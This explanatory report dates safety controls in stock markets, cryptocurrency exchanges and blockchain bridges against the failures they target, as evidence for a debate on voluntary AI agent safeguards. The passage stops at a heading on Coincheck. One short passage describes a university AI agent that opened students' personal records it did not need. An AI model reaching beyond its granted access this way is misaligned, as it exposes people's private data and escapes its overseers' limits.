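# Whether safety controls in fast-moving markets are adopted before or only after disasters

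## What the question asks and how to date a control

A safety control is a rule, device or check meant to prevent a failure or limit its damage. Stock exchanges have rules that stop trading when prices fall too far too fast. Cryptocurrency exchanges, where people trade digital tokens such as bitcoin, can keep most of their customers' tokens offline, out of reach of hackers. In a third market, tokens move between blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep in common) through systems called bridges, whose builders can pay outside specialists to search the code for errors before release. All three markets have had large failures. The question is whether the control aimed at each failure was adopted before it happened or only afterwards.

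The answer bears on a current dispute about AI agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. Most management of AI risks was still voluntary in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Wray (2026), in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards*, complained that safety "too often becomes urgent only after something goes wrong" and wanted developers to set limits on agents beforehand. If firms in comparable markets have adopted controls only after disasters, keeping agent safeguards voluntary means accepting that a disaster will come first.

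How bad it is to adopt a control only after a disaster depends on the size of the first disaster. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the extreme case, outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. He argued that trial and error is unworkable there because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. His argument strictly covers only risks of that kind, but a weaker version applies to any hazard whose first occurrence does far more damage than the control would have cost. People can still learn from such a disaster, but only after great harm.

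Aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts this history as a substantial reason for caution about predictions of catastrophe, but leaves open when the adaptation will come and how well it will work. Policymakers face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the present a "pre-disaster period" for AI, a phrase that, unlike the question of when controls are adopted, assumes a disaster will come.

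### Disasters, near misses and voluntary adoption

To compare markets, this report defines a disaster as a failure large enough to harm many people outside the firm or to threaten the market itself. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets a higher threshold, reserving "AI disaster" for a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or a society and may exceed its capacity to cope. A theft that emptied the accounts of 100,000 customers would meet this report's definition but probably not the OECD's.

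A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. Official definitions classify near misses differently. The workplace standard ISO 45001 treats a near miss as an incident in which nobody is harmed, according to OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace-safety agency. In the OECD's scheme, Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, a separate category from incidents. A count of incidents therefore includes near misses under ISO 45001 but not under the OECD's scheme.

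Many near misses are never counted. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) describes auditing a university's AI agent that was meant to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar. It had begun opening students' personal records, which it did not need, though it did nothing further with them. The engineers found this in the access logs and fixed it, but they kept no official record because no rule required it.

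A firm adopts a control voluntarily when no law or regulator requires it. This definition includes some borderline cases. A firm still counts as a volunteer if it installs a control because a regulator has threatened to impose one, or because its insurer or largest customer insisted.

### Four dates and a lag

Controls usually arrive in stages. Someone invents the device, and later a committee or a researcher recommends it. A few firms adopt it, then perhaps most do, and at some point a law or a regulator may make it binding. Years can separate these stages, and many controls never get through all of them. Even after a law passes, its requirements may not apply for years. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, as August points out. Until then, companies that report under those provisions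 do so voluntarily.

Dating a control requires four dates: when the hazard became public knowledge, when the failure occurred, when firms adopted the control, and when the control became binding. The lag is the time from the failure to the adoption of the control aimed at it, and it is negative if the control came first. The date of public knowledge is not used to calculate the lag, but it affects how to interpret it, because a firm that lacked protection against a hazard nobody had described is in a different position from one that had ten years of published warnings.

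A control can also be dated from when it became binding, which often gives a longer interval between the failure and the control. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the US nuclear regulator began a research programme on fire safety, which led to new rules five years later, in 1980, according to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). The date of the rules doesn't show when individual plants improved their own fire protection, and some may have done so sooner.

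An invented example shows how much the answer depends on which date is chosen. Two exchanges, Northgate and Southgate, trade grain contracts. In 2001 an engineer publishes a warning that a faulty trading program could flood an exchange with orders, and describes a cut-off switch that would stop it. Northgate installs the switch in 2003. In 2005 a runaway program at Southgate wipes out the savings of thousands of farmers. Southgate installs a switch in 2006, and most other exchanges have one by 2007. In 2009 a regulator requires every exchange to have one.

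| Date taken for the control | Interval from the 2005 failure | The control came |
|---|---|---|
| Invention and recommendation (2001) | −4 years | before |
| Adoption by the first firm (2003) | −2 years | before |
| Adoption by the firm that failed (2006) | +1 year | after |
| Adoption by most firms (2007) | +2 years | after |
| Binding rule (2009) | +4 years | after |

A lobbyist for the exchanges could truthfully tell a parliament that the industry had the switch two years before the disaster, and a critic could truthfully reply that the switch was not in use everywhere until four years after it. For voluntary adoption, the two dates that matter most are when the first adopter and the firm that failed each adopted the switch, because neither was legally required to and only the first adopter did so in time.

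The answer can also depend on which version of a control is dated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that some aviation certification became mandatory in the United States under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which industry leaders had championed because they thought aircraft would not sell without it. Much stricter standards followed high-profile accidents such as the Grand Canyon crash of 1956. Federal certification therefore began thirty years before that crash, but the stricter standards came after it. Since either date can be correct, any measurement of lag should specify both the control and the failure.

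### Five possible patterns

The dates for each firm can fall into one of five patterns. A firm may adopt a control before any disaster of the relevant kind has happened anywhere, as Northgate did.

It may also adopt a control early and then remove it before the kind of disaster the control was suited to prevent. This can happen without a formal decision. Barkett and colleagues describe how NASA's practice shifted before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA once required engineers to show that a flight was safe. Under pressure from a slipping schedule, it reversed the burden of proof, until engineers who urged caution had to prove a launch unsafe to stop it. Each flight that returned despite eroded seals made the next one easier to approve.

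A firm may act after another firm's disaster, and a country can act after a disaster abroad. Most of the harm from thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, fell outside the United States. *Certified Safe* (2024) puts the number of affected births in the United States at 17, yet the tragedy prompted new requirements in American drug law. This matters for the argument about voluntary adoption because one disaster is enough to bring a control to a whole market if firms learn from each other's disasters, while it takes many if each firm learns only from its own.

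Southgate acted after its own disaster. The United States followed the same pattern at the national level, requiring approval of medicines before sale only after one of them, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Finally, a firm or a whole market may not adopt the control even after the disaster. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) lists organisational errors that recur from one disaster to the next as "unlearned lessons". In such cases the lag has no end date yet, and an average that excludes them makes adoption look faster than it is.

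### The three markets and AI agents

A stock exchange matches buyers and sellers of company shares and publishes the resulting prices. Computers place and cancel most orders. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used exchange messages, including failed attempts to trade, to study races in which firms compete to act on the same out-of-date price. In the shares of the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London, these races happened about once a minute per share and most commonly lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. No supervisor can step in that quickly, so the typical control is an automatic circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a price moves by a set amount.

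A cryptocurrency exchange also matches buyers with sellers, but it usually does much more. Customers commonly leave their tokens with the exchange, which holds the secret keys needed to move them. The Financial Stability Board (2023), an international body that monitors the financial system, observed that some crypto firms run a trading platform alongside other services, a combination that traditional finance often restricts or splits between separate companies to prevent conflicts of interest. It gave FTX, before its failure, as an example. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, adds in *The financial stability implications of multifunction cryptoasset intermediaries* that certain combinations could worsen familiar weaknesses such as heavy borrowing or promising customers their money on demand while it is tied up elsewhere. Speed matters because trading never closes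 and a blockchain has no bank that can cancel a payment at the victim's request. Once a thief has moved the tokens, recovering them depends on tracing them or on somebody's cooperation.

Bridges exist because one blockchain cannot by itself check what has happened on another. A user deposits tokens in a program on the first chain, which locks them. Outside operators watch for the deposit and vouch for it to a program on the second chain, which creates ("mints") the same amount of stand-in tokens. To go back, the user destroys the stand-ins and the first program releases the deposit. *SoK: Security of Cross-chain Bridges* (2023) counted around 80 bridges and found that most of the 30 largest relied on outside operators and on this lock-and-mint scheme. Bridges attract thieves because they hand out valuable tokens on the strength of a message, as *SoK: Not Quite Water Under the Bridge* (2022)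 explains. A thief may exploit a bug in the code, which an audit (a review by outside specialists, usually before release) might have caught. A loss may also come from a set-up failure, where the fault lies in who held the keys or how someone configured the system, not in the code. Either way, a forged message can create stand-ins with no deposit behind them. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) warns that once stand-ins outnumber the deposits, the failure becomes a bank run, in which holders who redeem first get paid and the rest do not.

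An AI agent might book travel, write and run software, or process a company's invoices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, required each agent to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal (in practice, by making at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and handle vague instructions across related tasks. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its answer. Because an agent acts on its own, people have less chance to intervene before the damage. Agent safeguards are controls on what an agent can reach or do, such as limited permissions, isolation from other systems, human approval of risky steps, and monitoring.

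Agents are also fast-moving in that the products change quickly. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 came out or gained major new abilities in 2024 and 2025. A five-year lag, like the one after Browns Ferry, would be longer than most of them have existed in their present form.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Dated case histories show the order of events, and often the reasons people gave at the time, but not how common a pattern is. Barkett and colleagues study *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They concede that these cases establish how organisations drift towards failure, but not how often that drift ends in failure. A collection that starts from known disasters will also tend to miss controls that worked, so cases of early adoption need a separate search.

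Statistical comparisons of firms or trading days with and without a control can show whether losses differ. The control may not explain the difference, because a firm careful enough to pay for an audit may also be careful in other ways. Models and experiments examine firms' motives. They can show that firms benefit from waiting to adopt a control under stated assumptions, but not whether real firms face those conditions.

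There is less evidence for AI agents, and it is more recent. Staufer and colleagues compiled their index from public information and correspondence with developers, and did not test the agents' behaviour. In the index, "None" means a feature is confirmed absent, while "None found" means only that they found no public information about it. A company may use a safeguard for a year before mentioning it, so such a survey shows when a safeguard was disclosed more reliably than when it was adopted.

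Incident counts are even harder to interpret. Wray cites Stanford University's AI Index, which documented 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. More dangerous systems would produce such a rise, but so would wider use or better reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on 23 academic and industry experts, concludes that many security incidents involving agents will remain difficult to understand or reproduce until reports record how much autonomy the agent had, what it delegated, what it held in memory and which other agents it interacted with. The university agent that August audited had no official record of its actions, so it would not have been counted.

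## Stock exchanges: trading halts after the crashes of 1987 and 2010

In 1982 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) began trading futures on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. An index future lets a fund bet on the whole market, or protect itself against a fall, without buying or selling any shares. As a safety control, the exchange at first did not let the contract's price move more than 3% in a day. It removed that limit in 1983, and the contract traded without one until after the crash of 1987, according to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998). The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where most of the 500 companies' shares traded, had no circuit breaker either.

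By 1987 two trading strategies linked the futures to the shares. Funds that used "portfolio insurance" sold more futures the further the market fell. When the prices of the futures and the shares diverged, traders using "index arbitrage" bought whichever was cheaper and sold the other. This kept the two prices close on ordinary days, but it also meant that heavy selling of futures in Chicago soon led to heavy selling of shares in New York.

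The danger was public knowledge before the 1987 crash. Ruder (1987), the new chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of share trading, described it in *The Impact of Derivative Index Trading on the Securities Markets*, a speech he gave in Chicago on 6 October, thirteen days before the crash. He set out a chain of events that worried some commentators. Bad economic news pushes the price of index futures far below that of the shares, so arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares. The fall in share prices leads portfolio insurers to sell more futures, which opens the gap again, and the cycle repeats until the market collapses. Ruder said that the SEC was considering several responses, the first of them a halt of perhaps 30 minutes to an hour in trading both shares and futures.

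### The crash of October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Its worst one-day fall in the 1929 crash was 12.8%. American shares had lost about $1 trillion in four trading days, and the next morning the problems reached the clearing houses, which collect money from losing traders and pay it to the winners. *October Recollections* (Ruder, 1988) reports that two large firms waited several hours for payments of $916 million and $678 million. Rumours spread that clearing houses or big brokers would fail. None defaulted, partly because the Federal Reserve supplied cash, but the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) concluded that the strain had brought the financial system "to the brink".

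The CME had adopted a 3% daily limit on price moves in S&P 500 futures early, then removed it before the kind of crash it suited. On Monday, October 19, 1987, the futures fell 80.75 points, about 29%. The old limit would have stopped them after roughly 8 points, but it would not have stopped shares from falling. Funds that could no longer sell futures in Chicago might have sold shares in New York instead, so nobody can show that keeping the limit would have prevented the crash.

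John Phelan, the NYSE's chairman, had his board's authority to close the exchange but was determined not to use it. At eight that morning he told the major firms that the exchange would stay open whatever happened, according to Phelan (2007), *October 1987, A Retrospective*. But a little after 1 p.m. a newswire reported remarks by Ruder about a "very temporary" halt, and the Dow fell 112 points in the next hour (Financial History, 2018). The SEC quickly denied that it was discussing a closure. Selling was already heavy, so the report may not have caused the drop, but a trader who thinks the market might shut at any moment has a reason to sell before it does.

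The NYSE was already adding one useful control, greater computer capacity, when the crash came. It had started to expand from 200 million shares a day to 600 million, and Phelan expected to finish by 1989 or 1990. On 19 October 1987 traders exchanged 608 million shares, which strained systems at every stage. By October 1988 the NYSE could handle a 600-million-share day without significant delays, according to the SEC (1988). The crash seems to have sped up the expansion by about a year.

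### The Brady report and the halts of 1988

President Reagan gave the task force 60 days to explain the crash. It reported on 8 January 1988, 81 days after Black Monday, and its findings became known as the Brady report after its chairman, the banker Nicholas Brady. Its recommendations included circuit breakers coordinated across shares, options and futures.

The argument for trading halts had three parts. A pause would give firms time to settle up and check that their trading partners were solvent. It would let exchanges publish how many more sellers than buyers there were, which might attract bargain hunters. It would also dispel what the task force called the "illusion of liquidity", the belief of portfolio insurers that they could always sell huge amounts quickly. If funds knew in advance that trading might stop, they would be less likely to rely on a strategy that needed it to continue.

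The task force acknowledged that a halt could trap investors in positions they wanted to leave and could disrupt hedging, but it argued that the market had halted in October anyway. The NYSE's automated order system had clogged, telephone lines had jammed, and exchanges had suspended individual shares, options and futures without a common plan. The task force therefore saw the choice as between planned and unplanned halts. This is a good answer to people who thought markets should never close, but it does not settle how large a fall should trigger a halt or how long the halt should last.

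The NYSE introduced the first new control the day after the crash, much sooner than the report, by barring certain index arbitrage trades from its automated order system. In February 1988 it proposed a standing version, the "collar", which closed the system to index arbitrage whenever the Dow had moved 50 points from the previous close. SEC staff looked at two days in April when the Dow moved that far and found the collar largely ineffective, because firms sent their orders to the trading floor by hand, as the rule allowed.

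In May, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brought together the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the futures regulator, proposed a more forceful plan. All American markets in shares, options and share-index futures would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400 points. The Dow was then at about 2,100, so these were falls of roughly 12% and 19%.

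By Phelan's figures, the Dow was down about 200 points at 1:30 p.m. on Black Monday and lost another 305 by the close. If the rule had existed and prices had moved the same way, the first halt would have come soon after 1:30, when about half of the day's loss was still to come.

The Los Angeles Times' *Plan for Market Circuit Breakers Draws Criticism* (July 1988) reported objections to the plan from both sides. Robert Kirby, who had sat on the Brady task force, called the 250-point trigger "tokenism". Jeffrey Lane, president of the brokerage Shearson Lehman Hutton, also thought it came too late, since the market would already have broken. Jack Barbanel, who ran futures trading at another broker, objected to halts in general. He said the CME and the Hong Kong exchange had both shut during the crisis, and prices had fallen even faster when they reopened. Other professionals expected orders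 to build up during a halt, making it hard to find a fair reopening price.

The most awkward opponent was the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran the market for shares that did not trade on an exchange. A halt that did not cover those shares would have left a large part of the market open. The NASD's board had voted against circuit breakers in March and again in May, by large majorities according to its president. By the autumn, however, the NASD had filed its own rule, and the SEC approved it on 18 October 1988 together with those of the NYSE (Rule 80B) and two other exchanges. The rules took effect on 20 October, a year and a day after the crash.

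The exchanges adopted the halts voluntarily, in that no law required them to write the rules, but they did so after the 1987 crash, while Congress was holding hearings and four federal agencies were asking for the rule. Gould (1988), testifying for the Treasury that June, presented the agreement on halts as something the markets could do immediately, whereas legislation might drag on. For brokers, the halts were compulsory from the first day, because an exchange's rule binds every firm that trades there once the SEC approves it.

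### How the rule aged

The new halts were poorly coordinated in an early test. On Friday 13 October 1989, S&P 500 futures hit a 30-point limit set by the CME, while the Dow lost 191 points, according to the GAO's *Assessment of SEC and CFTC Studies* (1990). The Dow's fall was 59 points short of the NYSE's first trigger, so trading continued in New York after Chicago had reached its limit.

Investors blamed program trading, in which computers helped firms buy or sell whole baskets of shares at once. Under pressure from them, the NYSE asked brokers to halt the practice voluntarily, as the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Institutes Steps to Limit Program Trades* (1989) reported in early November. Phelan later recalled that the exchange asked firms four times in 1989 to stop program trading for their own accounts. Firms complied with the first request for two weeks, the second for ten days and the third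 for two days. After the fourth, they began trading again within hours. The exchange then published how much program trading each firm was doing, and angry customers forced the firms to explain themselves. Phelan was writing from memory 18 years later, and a firm that stopped trading gave up profits to any rival that did not. Even so, this is a rare case in which the same firms received the same voluntary request several times, and they complied for less time with each one.

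Rule 80B had a different weakness. Its triggers were fixed numbers of points, so they became smaller percentage falls as the Dow rose. The Working Group had foreseen this in 1988 and expected a review every quarter to keep the triggers near 12% and 20%. The exchanges made no significant change until July 1996, when the 250-point trigger was a fall of only 4.5% and the 400-point trigger a fall of 7%. They shortened the halts that month but did not change the triggers. After further urging from the regulators, they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points early in 1997. The SEC accepted the new triggers but said they were still too low.

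The halts were first triggered on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.5%, at 2:36 p.m. Trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of trading resuming, the Dow reached the second trigger, which required an hour's halt. This closed the market for the day 30 minutes early, with the Dow down 7.2%. Some traders cheered the first halt, while other investors felt crippled because they could not change their positions, according to CNN Money's *Dow's drop sparks curbs* (1997).

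The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) found that neither halt had been necessary. The Dow had fallen by 4.5% or more on 11 earlier days since 1945. Brokers had no unusual trouble with cash or filling orders, and most traders waited during the half-hour pause. The staff also suspected that fear of an early close had sped up the selling before the second halt, but one afternoon was not enough evidence to settle the question. Later statistical studies examined it.

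In April 1998 the exchanges replaced the fixed triggers set in points with falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow, which the NYSE would convert into points every quarter. At that month's prices they came to about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New 'Circuit Breakers' for Stock Trading*. To avoid another early close, the exchanges also shortened the afternoon halts, and a 10% fall at or after 2:30 p.m. would no longer stop trading.

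The collar stayed in place after this reform, although the regulators thought it outdated. Firms ran into it about 310 times in 1997, compared with about 130 times in the six years from 1990 to 1995, because 50 points had become a trivial move. By the time the NYSE dropped it in 2007, the collar had become a nuisance that protected very little.

### Why nothing halted on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now known as the flash crash. The plunge erased $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings*. The fall did not trigger the market-wide trading halts, Gaffney noted at the time in *SEC Approves Circuit Breakers for Stock Market*.

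The 2010 crash did not trigger a market-wide halt because the Dow was down a little over 9% at its lowest point, short of the 10% trigger. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the low came at about 2:45 p.m., and after 2:30 the market had to fall 20% to trigger a halt. The exchanges had written that exemption in response to the needless early close of 1997, and in 2010 it would have prevented the first halt during a real emergency.

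An index was also the wrong thing to watch, because some shares held up reasonably well while others briefly had almost no buyers. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, which had been trading at around $40, sold for one cent. In a joint report that September, the staff of the SEC and the futures regulator counted more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from where they had been moments before. The exchanges cancelled those trades and prices recovered quickly, so the flash crash did far less lasting harm than the crash of 1987, and in its losses it was closer to a near miss. It did threaten confidence in the market, since for a few minutes some prices bore no relation to the value of the companies.

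Controls on single products already existed elsewhere. The German derivatives exchange Eurex paused trading in any product whose price left a set range, and FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* reported that it did so several times that May, including on the 6th. According to the regulators' joint report, an automatic pause at the CME stopped trading in the main S&P 500 future for five seconds at 2:45 p.m. that day, and when trading resumed the price steadied and began to climb. The NYSE slowed trading in shares that were moving too fast, but by 2010 the same shares traded on many competing exchanges, so orders could go to an exchange that had not slowed trading. The Brady report had warned about uncoordinated halts 22 years earlier.

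The SEC approved halts for single shares on 10 June 2010, 35 days after the crash. If the share price of any company in the S&P 500 rose or fell 10% within five minutes, every exchange would pause trading in that company's shares for five minutes. The halts began the next day as a trial that was to run until 10 December, and the exchanges extended them to nearly all listed shares in 2011. This was much faster than the first halts, which took a year. The exchanges' executives had agreed to the plan, a trial covering 500 shares was a modest request, and nobody needed to argue any longer about whether markets should ever stop. Critics worried, as they had in 1988, that a pause would make traders more eager to sell as soon as it ended.

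A halt of this kind acts only after a bad trade has happened, and a single mistaken order could trigger it. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down". Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks* (2012) describes it as a mechanism to prevent trades outside a specified price band. For large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

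On the same day the SEC approved new market-wide triggers, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The first two now stop trading for 15 minutes, unless they come after 3:25 p.m., and the third closes the market for the day. In 1998 the regulators had said that halts were not meant for declines like a 7.2% fall in the Dow, but fourteen years later, after the flash crash, the SEC set the first trigger at almost exactly that size. Both measures were due to start by 4 February 2013, according to the Retirement Income Journal's *The SEC approves new circuit breakers to control market volatility* (2012), but they started on 8 April, nearly three years after the crash that prompted them.

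### The market access rule and Knight Capital

A third control was proposed before the crash of May 2010 and adopted after it. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first, so a faulty program could flood the market before anyone at the broker saw an order. In January 2010 the SEC proposed a rule requiring brokers to check every order automatically and block any that looked mistaken or exceeded a set limit on the firm's exposure. It adopted this market access rule on 3 November 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main parts from 14 July 2011.

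The SEC therefore proposed the rule almost four months before the flash crash and adopted it six months after. The crash may have helped the rule get adopted, but the SEC had already identified the hazard, and unchecked customer orders did not cause the events of 6 May. The adoption date alone would thus give the misleading impression that the rule was a response to the crash. A failure of the kind the rule addressed occurred on 1 August 2012, at a broker that had been subject to the rule for more than a year.

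Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight's staff installed new order-routing software on seven of eight servers but missed the last. The setting that switched on the new function also reactivated an old, disused one on the eighth server. That server kept sending orders because the old function no longer registered when earlier ones had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made about 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million and within days needed outside investors to rescue it.

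Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but staff had never connected that limit to anything that could block an order. An internal system had also sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

The loss was disastrous for Knight but fell mainly on its own shareholders, so it was a near miss for the market. The usual dates would make this case look like a success, because the regulator adopted the rule 21 months before the failure and the rule had bound the firm for the last twelve of them. But Knight still lacked the check that could have stopped the orders when the failure happened. When each firm has to build a control for itself, the date of the rule is a poor guide to when the control starts to work.

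### Halts in use: March 2020 and China in 2016

No market-wide halt occurred in the United States between 1997 and 2020, and a control that goes unused for 22 years may not work when it is needed. In August 2018 the SEC approved an NYSE rule requiring certain member firms to take part in scheduled tests of the halts (Nikolova, 2018, *SEC approves NYSE proposal to require certain members to take part*). The halts had by then existed for 30 years, and they were next used 19 months later.

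As the coronavirus pandemic spread in March 2020, 7% falls in the S&P 500 halted trading for 15 minutes on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The first three halts came within minutes of the opening. Prices fell further after some of the halts. On the 16th the index closed down 12%, its worst day since 1987, but it never reached the 13% fall that would have triggered a second halt. Trading resumed each time without the breakdowns of 1987. A year later, a working group of exchanges and trading firms reported to the SEC that the halts had operated as intended. This is good evidence that the halts worked mechanically, but it does not show that prices would have fallen further without them.

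The trading halts came a year too late for the 1987 crash, but they had been in place for more than three decades by the sell-off of 2020. Most of the benefit of a control adopted after a disaster comes in later crises like this one.

China's experience was much worse. After a crash in summer 2015, the authorities introduced market-wide halts on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the market hit both triggers. On 7 January it hit both again, and the exchanges closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the halts that evening, saying they had done more harm than good.

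The two triggers were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell had very little room before the second stopped trading until the next day. The first two American triggers of 2012 are six points apart, and only the third, at 20%, always ends the day. Barbanel's objection of 1988 therefore had some force, at least against a badly designed halt. Regulators also have a respectable reason to hesitate before rushing to copy a control after a disaster, since China prepared its halts in about half a year and kept them for four trading days.

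In the United States, the trial price bands became permanent in April 2019 and the trial market-wide halts in March 2022, both after years of renewals. Both controls covered only the regular trading day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In November 2024 the SEC approved a new exchange, 24X, that planned to trade 23 hours a day on weekdays. This opened a known gap in the controls' overnight coverage before any disaster had happened in those hours.

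### The four dates

Where the hazard was public earlier than anyone can date precisely, the table gives the latest date by which it was known.

| Control | Hazard publicly known | Failure | Adopted | Binding | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% daily limit on S&P 500 futures | By 6 October 1987 | 19 October 1987 | 1982, removed in 1983 | 1982 to 1983 | About −5 years, but absent on the day |
| Market-wide halts (Rule 80B) | By 6 October 1987 | 19 October 1987 | 18 October 1988 | 20 October 1988 | +1 year |
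| Percentage triggers for those halts | May 1988 | 27 October 1997 (needless halts) | April 1998 | 15 April 1998 | +6 months |
| Single-stock halts | Before May 2010 | 6 May 2010 | 10 June 2010 | 11 June 2010 | +35 days |
| Price bands and the 7% market-wide trigger | Before May 2010 | 6 May 2010 | 31 May 2012 | 8 April 2013 | +2 years |
| Market access rule | January 2010 | 1 August 2012 (Knight) | 3 November 2010 | 14 July 2011 | −21 months, but not working at Knight |
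| China's market-wide halts | By summer 2015 | Summer 2015 | December 2015 | 1 January 2016, suspended from 8 January | About +6 months |

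## Cryptocurrency exchanges: custody rules and reserves after major thefts

Five safety controls that could have protected cryptocurrency exchanges' customers were available by February 2014, when the Tokyo exchange Mt. Gox announced that about 850,000 bitcoins were missing. Cryptocurrency exchanges therefore had much less to invent than American exchanges and regulators, who had to design their trading halts after the crash of 1987.

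### Five controls and when they became available

An exchange can keep its secret keys in a cold wallet, a device that never connects to the internet, or in a hot wallet, which stays online so that withdrawals go out quickly. Cold storage has been possible since bitcoin began in January 2009, because a key is just a long number that any offline computer can generate. Transfers from a cold wallet are slower because somebody has to fetch the device to approve them.

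A multi-signature wallet releases tokens only when several key-holders approve, such as two out of three, so a thief with one stolen key cannot take them. Bitcoin's developers made such wallets practical with a change to the network's rules in April 2012.

Separating customers' assets from the firm's own is a much older practice than cryptocurrency trading, and American law has required it of futures brokers since 1936. Loss funds, which hold money to repay customers after a theft or failure, are also older. Deposit insurance has served this purpose for American bank customers since 1934.

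The newest of the five was proof of reserves, a public demonstration that an exchange holds at least as many tokens as it owes. The bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell had proposed a method by early 2014. The exchange adds its customers' balances in pairs, then adds those subtotals in pairs, until it reaches a single total. If it owes four customers 5, 3, 10 and 2 bitcoins, the subtotals are 8 and 12 and the total is 20. Each step also produces a short code that would change if anyone altered a figure below it. Customers can use these codes to check that the total includes their own balance, which takes about 20 steps even with a million customers. The exchange then shows that it controls at least 20 bitcoins by signing a message with the keys to those coins.

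The method covers only one moment, so an exchange could borrow tokens for the day. It also omits debts to anyone who is not a customer. Unless the method rules out negative balances, a false account with a balance of −8 would cut the apparent total of customer balances from 20 to 12. An exchange that leaves out a customer gets caught only if that customer checks.

### Mt. Gox and the first responses

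A break-in at Mt. Gox in June 2011 was a warning to its customers. Afterward, the exchange's owner, Mark Karpelès, moved 424,242 bitcoins in a single public transfer to show that it still had them. This crude proof of reserves did not show how many bitcoins Mt. Gox owed. Thieves had been draining its hot wallet since 2011, according to *The 10 Biggest Crypto Hacks in History* (2025), a ranking by Crystal Intelligence, a company that traces stolen tokens.

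Mt. Gox filed for bankruptcy protection on 28 February 2014. It announced that about 750,000 bitcoins belonging to customers and 100,000 of its own were missing, and it listed 127,000 creditors. The loss was worth $460 million at the time, according to Crystal Intelligence. Mt. Gox later found about 200,000 of the bitcoins.

Rival firms responded first. Four days before the filing, several, including Coinbase, Kraken and Bitstamp, issued a joint statement that distanced them from Mt. Gox and promised better protection of customers' money. In March, Kraken had an outside specialist check its reserves by Maxwell's method, and a few other exchanges did something similar that year. They published these checks more than eight years before FTX failed, but within weeks or months of Mt. Gox, so they too acted after another firm's disaster. The practice did not last, and Kraken resumed regular checks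 only in February 2022.

Japan took much longer. In June 2014 the governing party decided against regulating bitcoin for the time being, and a new trade body drew up voluntary guidelines. Parliament passed a registration law on 25 May 2016, 27 months after Mt. Gox's bankruptcy, and it took effect on 1 April 2017. Exchanges had to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA), keep customers' assets separate from their own and have an accountant check the separation every year. The law was a response both to Mt. Gox and to a 2015 call by the G7 countries to regulate virtual currencies to stop money laundering. Without that call, the law might have come even later.

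New York's financial regulator opened an inquiry into virtual currencies in August 2013, six months before Mt. Gox failed. It issued its final licence rules, known as the BitLicense, on 3 June 2015. That was 15 months after Mt. Gox failed and more than seven years before FTX did. A licensed firm must hold the same type and amount of tokens as it owes its customers, and may not sell, lend or pledge those tokens unless the customer instructs it to.

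Kraken left New York that August rather than apply for the licence. It had gone further than any other exchange in letting outsiders check its reserves, but firms that adopt a control voluntarily do not necessarily want a law that requires it. The licence would have made much the same promise about reserves binding, and Kraken refused mainly because of the other terms, such as the licence's cost and the disclosures it required.

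### Coincheck and Japan's tighter rules

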